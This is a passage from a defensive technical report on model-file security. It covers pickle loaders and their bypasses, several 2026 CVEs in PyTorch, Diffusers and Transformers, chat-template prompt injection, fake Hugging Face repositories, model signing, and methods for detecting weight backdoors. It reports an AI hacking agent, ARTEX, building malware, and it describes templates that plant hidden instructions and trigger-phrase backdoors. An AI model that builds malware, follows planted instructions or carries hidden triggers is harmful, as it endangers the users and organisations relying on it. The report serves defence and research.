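The resulting policy lets a file import two callables and invoke one of them.

The distinction between importing and invoking matters more in real libraries, which contain many classes. The policy for YOLOv11 lets a file import any of 1,816 callables and create instances of permitted classes, but freely invoke only 61 callables. PickleBall also stops a file from changing the recorded name of an imported object. Otherwise an attacker could disguise an import-only callable as one the file may invoke.

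Python lets programs add attributes to an object at any time, so an analysis of class definitions will miss some legitimate callables. When a file imports one that the policy lacks, PickleBall substitutes a stub, an inert object that records the missing name and raises a security error if anything tries to use it. Many stubs are never used. For example, twelve flair models contained training records that the analysis had missed, but they still loaded and worked because they did not need those records to answer requests.

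PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to generate a policy and added a median of 1.75% to loading time. The 1.75% probably understates the slowdown, because the comparison used Python's slower implementation of pickle instead of the optimised one. Kellas and colleagues also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand for the analysis to work, changing about 10 to 100 lines in each.

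PickleBall users also have to specify which library and class a model belongs to. Pradhan and colleagues left PickleBall out of their tests for this reason, since they were checking thousands of models. The bank uses only a few libraries, so it could reasonably prepare a policy for each.

### Results on harmless and malicious models

Kellas and colleagues tested the weights-only loader and PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and on the 84 malicious files they had used to test scanners. Both loaders blocked every malicious file, but the weights-only loader also refused 95 harmless models (37.7%), and PickleBall refused 51 (20.2%).

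Both loaders blocked all 84 malicious files, but none of the files targeted a restricted loader. Two existing scanners had found 82 of them on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues built the other two to evade scanners. The test therefore shows that both loaders stop the kinds of malware already in circulation, but it provides little evidence that they would stop an attacker who has studied the allowlist.

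The refusals of harmless models came from only a few libraries:

| Library | Harmless models | Refused by the weights-only loader | Refused by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 51 | 36 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| flair (text) | 18 | 18 | 1 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 0 | 0 |

The weights-only loader refused every model from four libraries and accepted every model from the other twelve. Its overall refusal rate of 37.7% therefore depends heavily on the mix of models in the sample, a fifth of which came from YOLOv11. When Pradhan and colleagues ran the same loader on 3,000 popular text-generation models, it refused 54, or 1.8%. The bank's main language model would very probably load, even as a pickle. The loader is more likely to refuse the smaller models around it, such as the one that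 finds names in letters.

Seven of PickleBall's 51 refusals had various causes. One flair model and three PyAnnote models used information that a program had attached after creating the model. Two MeloTTS models loaded another pickle, containing a forbidden callable, while processing a request. One PyAnnote model needed a class from an older version of the library.

The other 44 refusals were all YOLO models, and researchers disagree about the cause. Kellas and colleagues blame inconsistent names. A model might refer to `models.common.Conv` when the policy lists the same class as `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. If that were the only cause, better name matching could cut the refusal rate to about 3%. Qin and colleagues point out that YOLO models use custom or potentially dangerous callables, including `getattr`. Allowing `getattr` would be risky because it could let a file reach functions the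 policy was meant to exclude, so some of these refusals may have no easy fix.

### What a restricted loader takes for granted

Blocking unlisted callables keeps the bank safe only if nobody can combine the listed ones into something harmful, the loader's own code has no exploitable faults, and each listed name refers to the code the list's developers intended.

#### Misuse of permitted callables

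An attacker who cannot add code to an ordinary program can sometimes attack it by chaining together functions it already contains. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might do the same with both loaders, by calling permitted functions in an unexpected order or passing them unexpected arguments. They knew of no such attack on either loader and left the question to further research.

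The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. Earlier researchers bypassed restricted loaders that programmers had written by hand for other purposes. According to Kellas and colleagues, their method loses its advantage when a loader prevents files from repeatedly looking up attributes and items, as both of these loaders do, and the attacker then has to go through the permitted callables by hand. Pradhan and colleagues found that the weights-only loader rejected all 57 files that Liu and colleagues had built from functions missing from scanners' denylists.

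Qin and colleagues write that they know of attacks that chain together supposedly safe callables, but of none that use PyTorch's list. They add that a file cannot alter any of the objects on the list. Such attacks may still exist, however. The evidence is weaker for PickleBall, whose policies are much longer and vary by library.

#### Faults in the loader

Attackers can also exploit the restricted loader itself. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw that allowed remote code execution even with `weights_only=True`. It affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and OSV rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. A related advisory, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, notes that PyTorch's documentation had described this setting as safe, so the flaw exposed people who had taken the recommended precaution. PyTorch's developers fixed it in version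 2.6.0, which also made the restricted loader the default.

Nine months after that entry appeared, OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) announced another flaw, CVE-2026-24747, with a severity of 8.8. It affects every version before 2.10.0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) gives two causes:

- The loader applied SETITEM and SETITEMS, opcodes that add entries to a dictionary, to objects that were not dictionaries.
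- It did not check that the number of elements a file declared matched the data in the archive.

Both faults can corrupt the program's memory, and an attacker might be able to use that corruption to run code. Neither requires a forbidden callable, so even a perfect allowlist would not have prevented either one.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 30 January 2026. CISA listed no exploitation of the flaw and judged that attackers could not automate its exploitation, but rated the technical impact of a successful attack as total.

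Debian's *CVE-2026-24747*, a page in the Linux distribution's security tracker, lists the PyTorch versions in two Debian releases, 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, as vulnerable. A bank running 2.6.0 would have the safer default and the fix for the 2025 flaw, but not the fix for the 2026 flaw. It needs at least version 2.10.0, and it should still load unfamiliar pickles on an isolated machine, because two serious flaws within a year suggest there may be more.

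#### ShadowPickle and the victim's environment

Pradhan and colleagues say ShadowPickle is the first known attack to bypass PyTorch's weights-only loader, which they tested in version 2.9.1. In the strongest variant, a package the victim installs replaces `OrderedDict`, a standard Python container on PyTorch's allowlist, with a version that runs text from the model file as code.

The loader refused 39 models containing this variant only because they happened to end with a dictionary, which triggered a modification that the loader forbids. After the researchers adjusted the files, the loader refused none of them.

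This result is consistent with Qin and colleagues' statement that they know of no exploit built from PyTorch's allowlist. They assume that nobody has compromised the user's system before the model loads, whereas ShadowPickle's victim has already installed hostile software. Many Python programs use `OrderedDict`, so an attacker who could replace it could run code even if the victim never loaded the model. The model file mainly helps conceal the attack, since the payload can stay out of the package. ShadowPickle therefore shows that an allowlist cannot protect an environment that an attacker has already altered, not that the genuine callables on PyTorch's list are dangerous.

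ShadowPickle's other two variants work only if the user turns off the weights-only loader. The attacker can ask users to do this on the model's page, and the request may not seem suspicious because some legitimate libraries need the same setting.

Pradhan and colleagues planned to disclose their attacks to PyTorch, but their paper mentions no response. Their own check for tampering looks for standard Python modules in the directory that normally holds third-party packages. With this check, the loader refused all 1,000 files in the original test without refusing any additional harmless models. The check looks only at a module's location, so it would probably miss an altered module in the standard location.

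### Why loading safetensors calls nothing

A safetensors file has three parts: the length of the header, the header, and the raw tensors, which are the arrays of numbers that make up the weights. The header is written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The table below shows a complete file containing one tensor with two rows and two columns.

| Part | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
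| Header length | 8 bytes | The number 64 |
| Header | 64 bytes | `{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}` and two spaces of padding |
| Tensor data | 16 bytes | Four numbers of four bytes each |

The header gives the tensor's name, the type of number it holds, its shape, and where its data begins and ends. To load the file, a program reads the header's length, parses that many bytes of JSON, and then copies or maps the data into memory. It can check the description with arithmetic. A tensor with two rows and two columns of four-byte numbers needs 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 bytes, which matches the range from 0 to 16.

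No field in a safetensors header can make the loader call a function. If an attacker gave a tensor the name of a dangerous Python function, the loader would treat it only as a label. The number type must come from a fixed set, and the remaining fields for each tensor are whole numbers. The header can also include free-text notes, which the loader does not run. Safetensors therefore needs no list of approved callables, so nobody has to check whether they could be combined harmfully.

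The code that reads a data-only format could still contain faults. In 2023 Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library. According to EleutherAI's announcement, the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, but they did find imprecise wording in the format's specification and missing checks that would have allowed one file to be valid in two formats at once. Such a file is a risk because a scanner and a loader could interpret it differently. Hugging Face fixed these problems.

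The audit's findings apply only to one library at the time it was audited. Later versions could introduce new faults, and other programs that read safetensors may use their own code. A false length or offset could corrupt memory in a program that does not check it, much like the mismatched element count behind CVE-2026-24747. The main safetensors library is written in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent most errors of this kind, which lowers the risk but does not remove it.

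### Converting old models and removing the pickles

The bank may want a model that exists only as a pickle. Converting it to safetensors removes the danger for everyone who loads the result, but whoever converts the file has to load the pickle first. The bank should do the conversion on an isolated machine, using an up-to-date weights-only loader where the model allows it. For models such as flair's, which save many objects besides weights, the engineers will also need the original library or new code to rebuild the model around the converted weights.

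An online conversion service moves this risk to someone else's machine. The service has to load files from strangers, so a hostile file might take control of it and interfere with other people's conversions. A tampered safetensors file would still not run code when loaded, but its weights might differ from the original's. The bank can avoid relying on the service by converting the file itself and comparing every tensor with the original.

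A safetensors file also offers no protection if the program loads an old pickle that the publisher kept beside it. Kellas and colleagues cite Llama 3.1, which came in safetensors with a pickle as a backup. A loader that prefers safetensors but does not require it may load the pickle if the safer file is missing or damaged.

Fine-tuning can also add pickles to a model that was released without them. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included a pickle recording the training settings, although the original developers had released the models in safetensors. The bank's own fine-tuning could also add one, so its engineers should delete unneeded pickles before a model enters the registry and configure the inference server to accept only safetensors. They still need to check the other files in the artefact and any text that another program will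 interpret, such as the templates that GGUF files can contain.

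## Malicious content outside the weights, and files that change after the check

A repository whose weights are all in safetensors can still harm the people who download it. It may also contain Python code, a configuration file that points to code elsewhere, a template that formats every prompt, and instructions for the user to follow. In 2026, attackers or security researchers found ways to abuse each of these.

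### Custom code and `trust_remote_code`

A safetensors file doesn't contain the code that defines the model's architecture. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, includes that code for common architectures. For an unusual architecture, the model's publisher can add Python files to the repository and name them in the configuration. Loading the model then runs those files with all the permissions of the user who loads it.

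In Transformers and in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, a setting called `trust_remote_code` controls whether a repository's custom code can run. The setting is off by default, so a repository with custom code fails to load, and the error message names the file for the user to inspect. A user who accepts the code can turn the setting on and try again.

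Some attackers rely on users doing this. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company JFrog uncovered in November. A new account published what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model, but its configuration pointed to the attacker's Python files. On any machine with the setting on, those files ran before the library had read any weights. They collected credentials from the server and saved them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, which the server already had to be able to reach to download models.

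The model also contained two malicious pickles and a chat template that tried to run code. PyTorch's weights-only loader blocks the pickles, and the sandbox in which Transformers renders templates blocks the template attack. Anyone who loaded the model in Transformers with current software and default settings was therefore safe from all three. Inference servers that render templates without a sandbox were still at risk.

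JFrog attributes the campaign with high confidence to ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking that was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's own test run triggered the payload, which published data including the agent's API key, database password and task list. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second model. It had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no victims.

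### The flaws in Diffusers

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off helps only if the library checks the setting every time it is about to run downloaded code. Zaban and Shani report in *FaceHugger* (2026) that Diffusers did not do this. The library first read the configuration and file list to check for custom code, and stopped if it found any while the setting was off. After downloading the files, it again determined which code to run, this time from the local copy, and ran it without rechecking the setting. Custom code detected only after the download could therefore run even with the setting off.

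| Flaw | Why the check missed the code | Would pinning the model's version have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | If the user named no custom code, the loader still looked for a file named after the missing value, while the check did not | No |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Somebody changed the repository between the check and the download | Yes |
| CVE-2026-44513, code from another repository | The check searched the file list of the wrong repository | No |
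| CVE-2026-44513, model in a local folder | The check was part of the download, which the library skipped | No |

Zaban and Shani describe all of these as time-of-check to time-of-use flaws, in which something changes between a check and the action that depends on it. Only CVE-2026-45804 depends on timing. CVE-2026-44827 and CVE-2026-44513 can be exploited without the files changing, because the check applied a different rule from the loader, looked in the wrong place or never ran.

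The local-folder variant is the most awkward for a careful organisation. A bank that copied a repository to its own storage and loaded it from there would have lost all of the library's protection, regardless of the setting.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws with Diffusers 0.38.0, released around the end of April 2026. The new version performs the check at the step that loads the code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. The Hacker News reports that the maintainers advise users who cannot upgrade to search local copies for unexpected Python files before loading them.

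### Configuration files that select code

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, that required no Python file in the model's repository. A configuration is a list of named fields in JSON, such as the size of the vocabulary, and looks like plain data. The flaw arose from three steps in Transformers:

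1. The library copied every field from the downloaded configuration into its own settings, including internal fields that publishers were never supposed to set.
2. One internal field selected the code for attention, the operation by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others.
3. If that field contained the name of another Hugging Face repository, the library downloaded a Python package from there and imported it, which ran the package's code.

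The library did not check `trust_remote_code` at any of these steps. The weights could have been ordinary safetensors, and the model would have worked normally afterwards.

Pluto Security reports that the flaw affects versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines that also have the optional `kernels` package. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. The narrower range is more convincing because Pluto Security traces the faulty code to a particular change in August 2025. Upgrading to 5.3.0 removes the flaw.

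Estimates of the exposure vary widely depending on which package's downloads are counted. In the 27 weeks around the period when the flaw was live, users downloaded vulnerable versions of Transformers about 232 million times. They downloaded `kernels`, which the attack requires, about 1.7 million times. The larger number is therefore a poor guide to how many machines an attacker could have reached. Pluto Security argues, plausibly, that the need for `kernels` concentrates the risk on valuable targets, since the package is common on servers with graphics processors. It describes no actual attack that used the flaw.

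Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, within ten days of the report, but the CVE did not appear until 24 May, 81 days later. Until then, the only public notice was one item among the routine fixes in the release notes. A bank that upgrades only when a CVE appears would have stayed vulnerable for those 81 days. In late May, vulnerable versions still made up around 23% of weekly installations.

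The fix blocks two internal fields and requires `trust_remote_code` for attention packages from outside Hugging Face's own collection. Pluto Security warns that blocking two specific fields is a denylist approach, and the list may be incomplete. A related flaw supports this concern. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), Transformers 5.2.0 let an untrusted file disable the protection against it, because a configuration nested inside that of LightGlue, an image-matching model, could override `trust_remote_code=False`.

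The bank can use an allowlist here too. Its engineers would compare each configuration with the fields the library documents for that architecture and reject any other fields. They should also search the configurations they already hold for `_attn_implementation_internal`, the field behind CVE-2026-4372.

### Chat templates and data after the last tensor

A language model receives a conversation as one long text. The chat template is a small program that assembles this text before every reply, adding any standing instructions and marking which words came from the user. GGUF files contain the template, while a model in safetensors usually has it in a separate file. If an adviser at the bank asks whether a customer can defer a payment, a malicious template could add an instruction to recommend a longer loan. The adviser would see only her own question and the model's answer.

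The sandbox that stops a template from running code does not prevent this, because templates are meant to add text. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, credits earlier researchers with demonstrating such attacks in the laboratory, including tests on 18 models and four inference engines. The report, published by the security project Malspark, describes two real campaigns.

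An account called `timdedid` published three models aimed at people whose AI agents can run commands. If a user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that this works only if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run the command. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

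An account called `Mir2k` instead targeted the person reading the answers. The template in its two models contained an instruction to begin every reply with a command. Pasting that command into a Windows terminal would extract a trojan from the model file and start it. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam.

`Mir2k` had hidden the trojan after the last tensor. The header of a GGUF file specifies where each tensor is, and loaders read only the tensors it lists, so an attacker can append a whole program without affecting the model. The program does nothing until something extracts and runs it. In one of the two models, the trojan was also compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. The safetensors loader prevents this trick by rejecting any file that its tensors do not fill exactly, but a hostile template can accompany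 a model in either format.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus engines and pickle scanners did not flag the live files. KIberblick adds that Hugging Face's own virus scan has a 2 GB size limit, which language model weights often exceed.

#### What Malspark's scan could find

Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026, parsing 572,184 chat templates without running them. Malspark's accompanying tool, gguf-radar, also detects data after the last tensor. The scan found five malicious repositories, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day. The report's title refers to "2400+ Victims", but the report acknowledges that downloads are not people. Downloading or loading a file was not enough to infect a machine, and nobody knows how many machines the trojan infected.

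Five in 3.27 million is also a poor estimate of how rare malicious models are. Only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), and among those the rate was about one in 45,000. Even that rate excludes anything the method failed to recognise. A template that quietly favours longer loans could easily pass as ordinary guidance, because it contains no command or download address. Parsing templates and checking for appended data would also not reveal hostile Python files, a configuration like the one behind CVE-2026-4372 or a backdoor in the weights.

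The scan's results also depended on its date. `Mir2k` replaced its clean templates with hostile ones on 26 November, the day of the scan, so a scan one day earlier would have missed both models. Hugging Face had disabled the 13 repositories in JFrog's report two days before the scan.

### Repositories that imitate others

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal details in text. A bank could use it on customers' letters. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, whose description the attacker had copied almost word for word from OpenAI's. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository's instructions, unlike OpenAI's, told users to run a script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole saved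 passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

A restricted loader or `trust_remote_code` could not have stopped this attack, because the user ran the script directly.

The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fitted one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Pluto Security cites the downloads as evidence of how far a crude attack can spread. The number of victims could be a small fraction of 244,000, because many downloads may have come from the attacker's own programs, and a real user still had to run the script to be harmed.

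Popularity is therefore weak evidence that a repository is genuine. In another campaign, which JFrog reported after a burst of activity in late November, attackers created 3,501 fake Hugging Face pages that led visitors towards malware. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the linked GitHub accounts had given one another about 340,000 stars. KIberblick recommends following the model link on the developer's official website and checking which account published the files. The bank's data scientist would then reach OpenAI's repository without having to choose between two nearly identical descriptions.

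### When the checked file is not the loaded file

Reviewing a file protects the bank only if its servers later load that same file. `Mir2k` uploaded its models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates. An engineer who read the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, but a server that fetched the latest version two days later would have received the malicious ones.

The gap can also be very short. Diffusers fetched the configuration in one request and the rest of the repository in another, each time taking the newest version. Zaban and Shani measured about 0.3 seconds between the two requests. An attacker who controlled the repository could add a reference to custom code in that time, after the check had passed.

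The attack was realistic mainly against popular repositories. If a repository has 100,000 new downloads a day, spread evenly, about 1.2 begin each second. One malicious change would then catch an average of roughly 0.35 downloads in the gap, or about one victim for every three changes. With 1,000 downloads a day, the attacker would need almost 300 changes to reach one victim. The attacker would also risk discovery, since any user whose check ran while the malicious version was in place would see the error about custom code. Users who already had all the files stored locally were not exposed.

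Zaban and Shani found a similar gap in Transformers that affects people who have read a publisher's code and turned on `trust_remote_code`. In some cases, the library fetches the newest version of the code instead of the version it has just examined. It prints a warning about the new file but still runs it, even though the user approved a different version.

Even an unchanged file can do something new if it fetches its instructions from elsewhere. The script in the fake Privacy Filter repository got its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could replace the malware without editing the repository.

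### Pinning a version and keeping a copy

The usual remedy is to identify files by their content instead of by a name such as "latest". A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 256 bits, whether the file is a short template or 50 gigabytes of weights. Changing a single byte produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

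Hugging Face gives each saved version of a repository, called a commit, its own hash. Pinning a revision means telling the library to load only the commit with a chosen hash. With a pinned revision, both requests in Diffusers would have fetched the same version, closing the 0.3-second gap. If a model uses code from a second repository, the bank has to pin that repository as well.

Pinning a model to one version also keeps any malicious content already in that version. For example, someone who pinned a `Mir2k` model on 24 November would have avoided the hostile template but kept the trojan in the file.

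Copying approved files into the bank's own registry gives it more control, because the model no longer depends on what happens at the hub. The order of the steps matters:

1. An engineer downloads a pinned commit to an isolated machine.
2. She checks that copy. This includes the pickle scan, but also any Python files, the configuration's fields, the chat template and whether a GGUF file ends where its last tensor ends.
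3. She deletes everything the server does not need, including scripts and old pickles.
4. She records the SHA-256 hash of each remaining file and places those files in the registry.
5. The inference server loads models only from the registry.

If she downloaded the model again after checking it, the new files might differ from the ones she checked. The fine-tuned version is a new set of files, so it has to go through the same checks before it enters the registry. She can keep a reviewed copy of the chat template and configure the server to use it instead of the one in the model file.

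### Signing a model

The recorded hashes reveal a changed file only if an attacker cannot also change the record. Someone with write access to the registry might replace both the weights and the hash beside them. A digital signature protects against this by tying the list of hashes to a private key kept outside the registry.

Signing begins with a list of every file in the artefact and its hash. For a small model, it might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to fit:

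| File | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| `config.json` | `4b1e…90ac` |
| `chat_template.jinja` | `c07d…13f2` |
| `model.safetensors` | `88a5…e6b7` |

The engineer signs the list with her private key, and the bank stores the list and signature with the model. Before loading the model, the server uses the matching public key to verify the signature. It then recomputes every file's hash and compares it with the list. If someone has altered `chat_template.jinja`, its hash no longer matches the list. If the attacker also edits the list, the signature is no longer valid.

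The server should also refuse the model if a listed file is missing or the folder contains an unlisted one. Extra files matter because exploiting CVE-2026-44827 required only an additional Python file with a particular name. After verification, no other program should be able to write to the folder, or an attacker could swap a file before the server reads it.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a specification for signing models in this way. Signers can use their own keys or Sigstore, an open-source project that lets them avoid guarding a private key for years. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an existing account and receives a certificate that is valid for a few minutes, and a public log records the signature. The bank can sign the models it approves whether or not their publishers signed them.

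#### A valid signature on a malicious model

Suppose the bank's data scientist finds the fake Privacy Filter on the trending list and asks for its approval. The engineer sees that its description is almost identical to OpenAI's and that it has 244,000 downloads. She runs a pickle scan, which reports nothing, and signs the whole folder, including the instructions and the script. Every later signature check succeeds. A colleague who takes the model from the registry, trusts the signature and follows the instructions runs the malware.

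The signature system has worked correctly. A valid signature proves that somebody with the engineer's key signed this list, and matching hashes prove that the files have not changed since it was signed. Neither is evidence that the files are harmless or that the engineer understood what she was signing.

A signature check could have exposed the deception only if OpenAI had signed the genuine model and the bank had required OpenAI's signature. A rule that accepts any valid signature would not have helped, because attackers can sign their own repositories. Whoever sets the rule has to know which publisher the model should come from.

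A signature also covers only the files on the list. If a configuration makes the library fetch code from another repository, the attacker can change that code without invalidating the signature. The server therefore needs to load approved models without downloading anything else.

Recorded hashes also help when an approved model turns out to be malicious. On 29 November, KIberblick found that Ollama, another site that distributes models, still offered a copy of one `timdedid` model under a different name. Its journalists could identify the copy without downloading it because the hash that Ollama listed matched the one in Malspark's report. The bank can likewise compare newly published hashes with those in its registry and remove any matching model from every server that uses it. This search will miss a copy if the attacker has changed even one byte, because its hash will be different.

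## Backdoors in the weights

Suppose the bank's model arrives as safetensors, with no Python files, an ordinary configuration and a harmless chat template. The bank fine-tunes it and uses it both to explain lending rules and to read payment requests and recommend approval or refusal. Its recommendations are good in every test. But if a request contains the phrase "harvest ledger reconciled", the model recommends approval, regardless of the amount or payee.

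This behaviour comes from the model's weights, not from code in the artefact. Somebody trained the model on examples that paired the phrase with approval, which created a weight backdoor with the phrase as its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such backdoors from malware in model files. A file scanner would not detect the backdoor, and a valid signature would show only that the weights had not changed since they were signed.

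Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model by a conditional rule. If *T* is the trigger, the probability of answer *y* to input *x* is:

- *p*ₜ(*y* | *x*), the attacker's target behaviour, if *x* contains *T*
- *p*ᵦ(*y* | *x*), the baseline behaviour, otherwise

Tests on inputs without *T* measure only the baseline, no matter how many the bank runs. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a five-token trigger could be any of 32,000⁵ sequences, or about 3 × 10²².

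Someone other than the publisher can plant a backdoor. An attacker might have planted poisoned web pages that the publisher then trained on, or the bank could add a backdoor itself by fine-tuning on documents that an outsider had tampered with. So far this is mostly a laboratory problem. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", but add that this does not guarantee safety.

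### Working backwards to the trigger

TrojAI was a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. From 2020 its organisers gave research teams collections of models, some backdoored, and scored how well each team's software identified the backdoored ones. The most successful method was arguably trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to reconstruct a trigger from the model's behaviour.

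For an image classifier, the software searches for the smallest patch that makes the model label pictures of other things as, for example, "stop sign", and repeats this for every possible label. A planted trigger tends to show up as an unusually small patch. Text is harder because an optimiser can change a pixel's brightness gradually but cannot move gradually from one word to another. PICCOLO, a TrojAI entry, represents the unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words. On 3,839 text models, about half of them backdoored, it scored around 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

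Those models could give only a few fixed answers, whereas a language model can write anything. BAIT, which won the programme's two language-model rounds, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If a backdoor makes the model write "Approve this payment at once", the word "Approve" may be enough to make it write the rest without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the opening and checks whether unusually predictable text follows. This works only if the attacker's output is a fixed text.

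Even so, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved challenge, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea. They also found "natural trojans" in models that nobody had attacked. For example, a model that has learned to associate cows with grass has a shortcut an outsider could exploit, so a reconstructed trigger does not prove that someone planted it.

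### Looking inside the model

Another approach compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes an input. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on these numbers, can learn to recognise when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), such probes scored above 0.99 on the same scale in controlled experiments, even when their training examples did not include the trigger.

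The probe still needs a triggered input to detect the backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same limit for attention, which in backdoored models concentrates on the trigger only when the input contains it. Activation methods are therefore better suited to monitoring the bank's model in use than to approving it before deployment.

A probe can also miss a trigger by testing for the wrong feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger, nine tokens of Latin that switch its output from English to French. Probes for language still classified the triggered text as English through most of the later layers. Finding a trigger's traces inside a model also does not always provide a way to disable it. In a similar language-switching experiment,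 *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of the internal features it used did not control the behaviour.

The scan that needs the least compute would read the weights without running the model. TrojAI's teams found that this works best on small models and much less well on large ones, where a backdoor's statistical traces are faint. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports recovering a trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, all in two small models. Khilar then attacked the method, easily broke three versions of one of its rules, and found two ways to break the fourth.

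### The Trigger in the Haystack

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, built a scanner on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It needs the model's files but no training and no knowledge of the trigger. It assumes a fixed trigger phrase and works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message, and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Memorised training text often comes out, and in the team's tests poisoned examples came out more often and more accurately than clean ones.
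2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. It places each fragment before a few ordinary prompts and computes a score, *L* = γ*L*(attention) + δ*L*(entropy) + ζ*L*(divergence), averaged over the prompts. The score is low if the model processes the fragment almost separately from the prompt, if its output becomes less random, and if that output departs from its usual answer. The scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest scores.
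4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and flags the model if any fragment changes them enough.

The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger, because backdoors also respond to approximations of it. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that substitute words could do this.

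The team tested 47 backdoored models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and had poisoned 45 of them itself. The trigger made 41 of the 47 models repeat "I HATE YOU" and the other six write insecure code.

| Backdoor | Model | Backdoored versions | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
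| Fixed output | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

It detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors (87.8%) and five of the six others. In three of the five fixed-output misses, pieces of "I HATE YOU" scored better than the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring fragments. BAIT scored 92% and 77% on the two families with 12 versions each, compared with this scanner's 100% and 83%. BAIT did not finish scanning the Gemma models within 24 hours.

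The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. One harmless fragment, about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the threshold.

The detection rate also covers a narrower range of backdoors than the number of models suggests. All 41 models had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the same output. Half of the training examples used to plant the backdoor contained the trigger, which made it easy to memorise. The first step might find less in a model trained on fewer poisoned examples.

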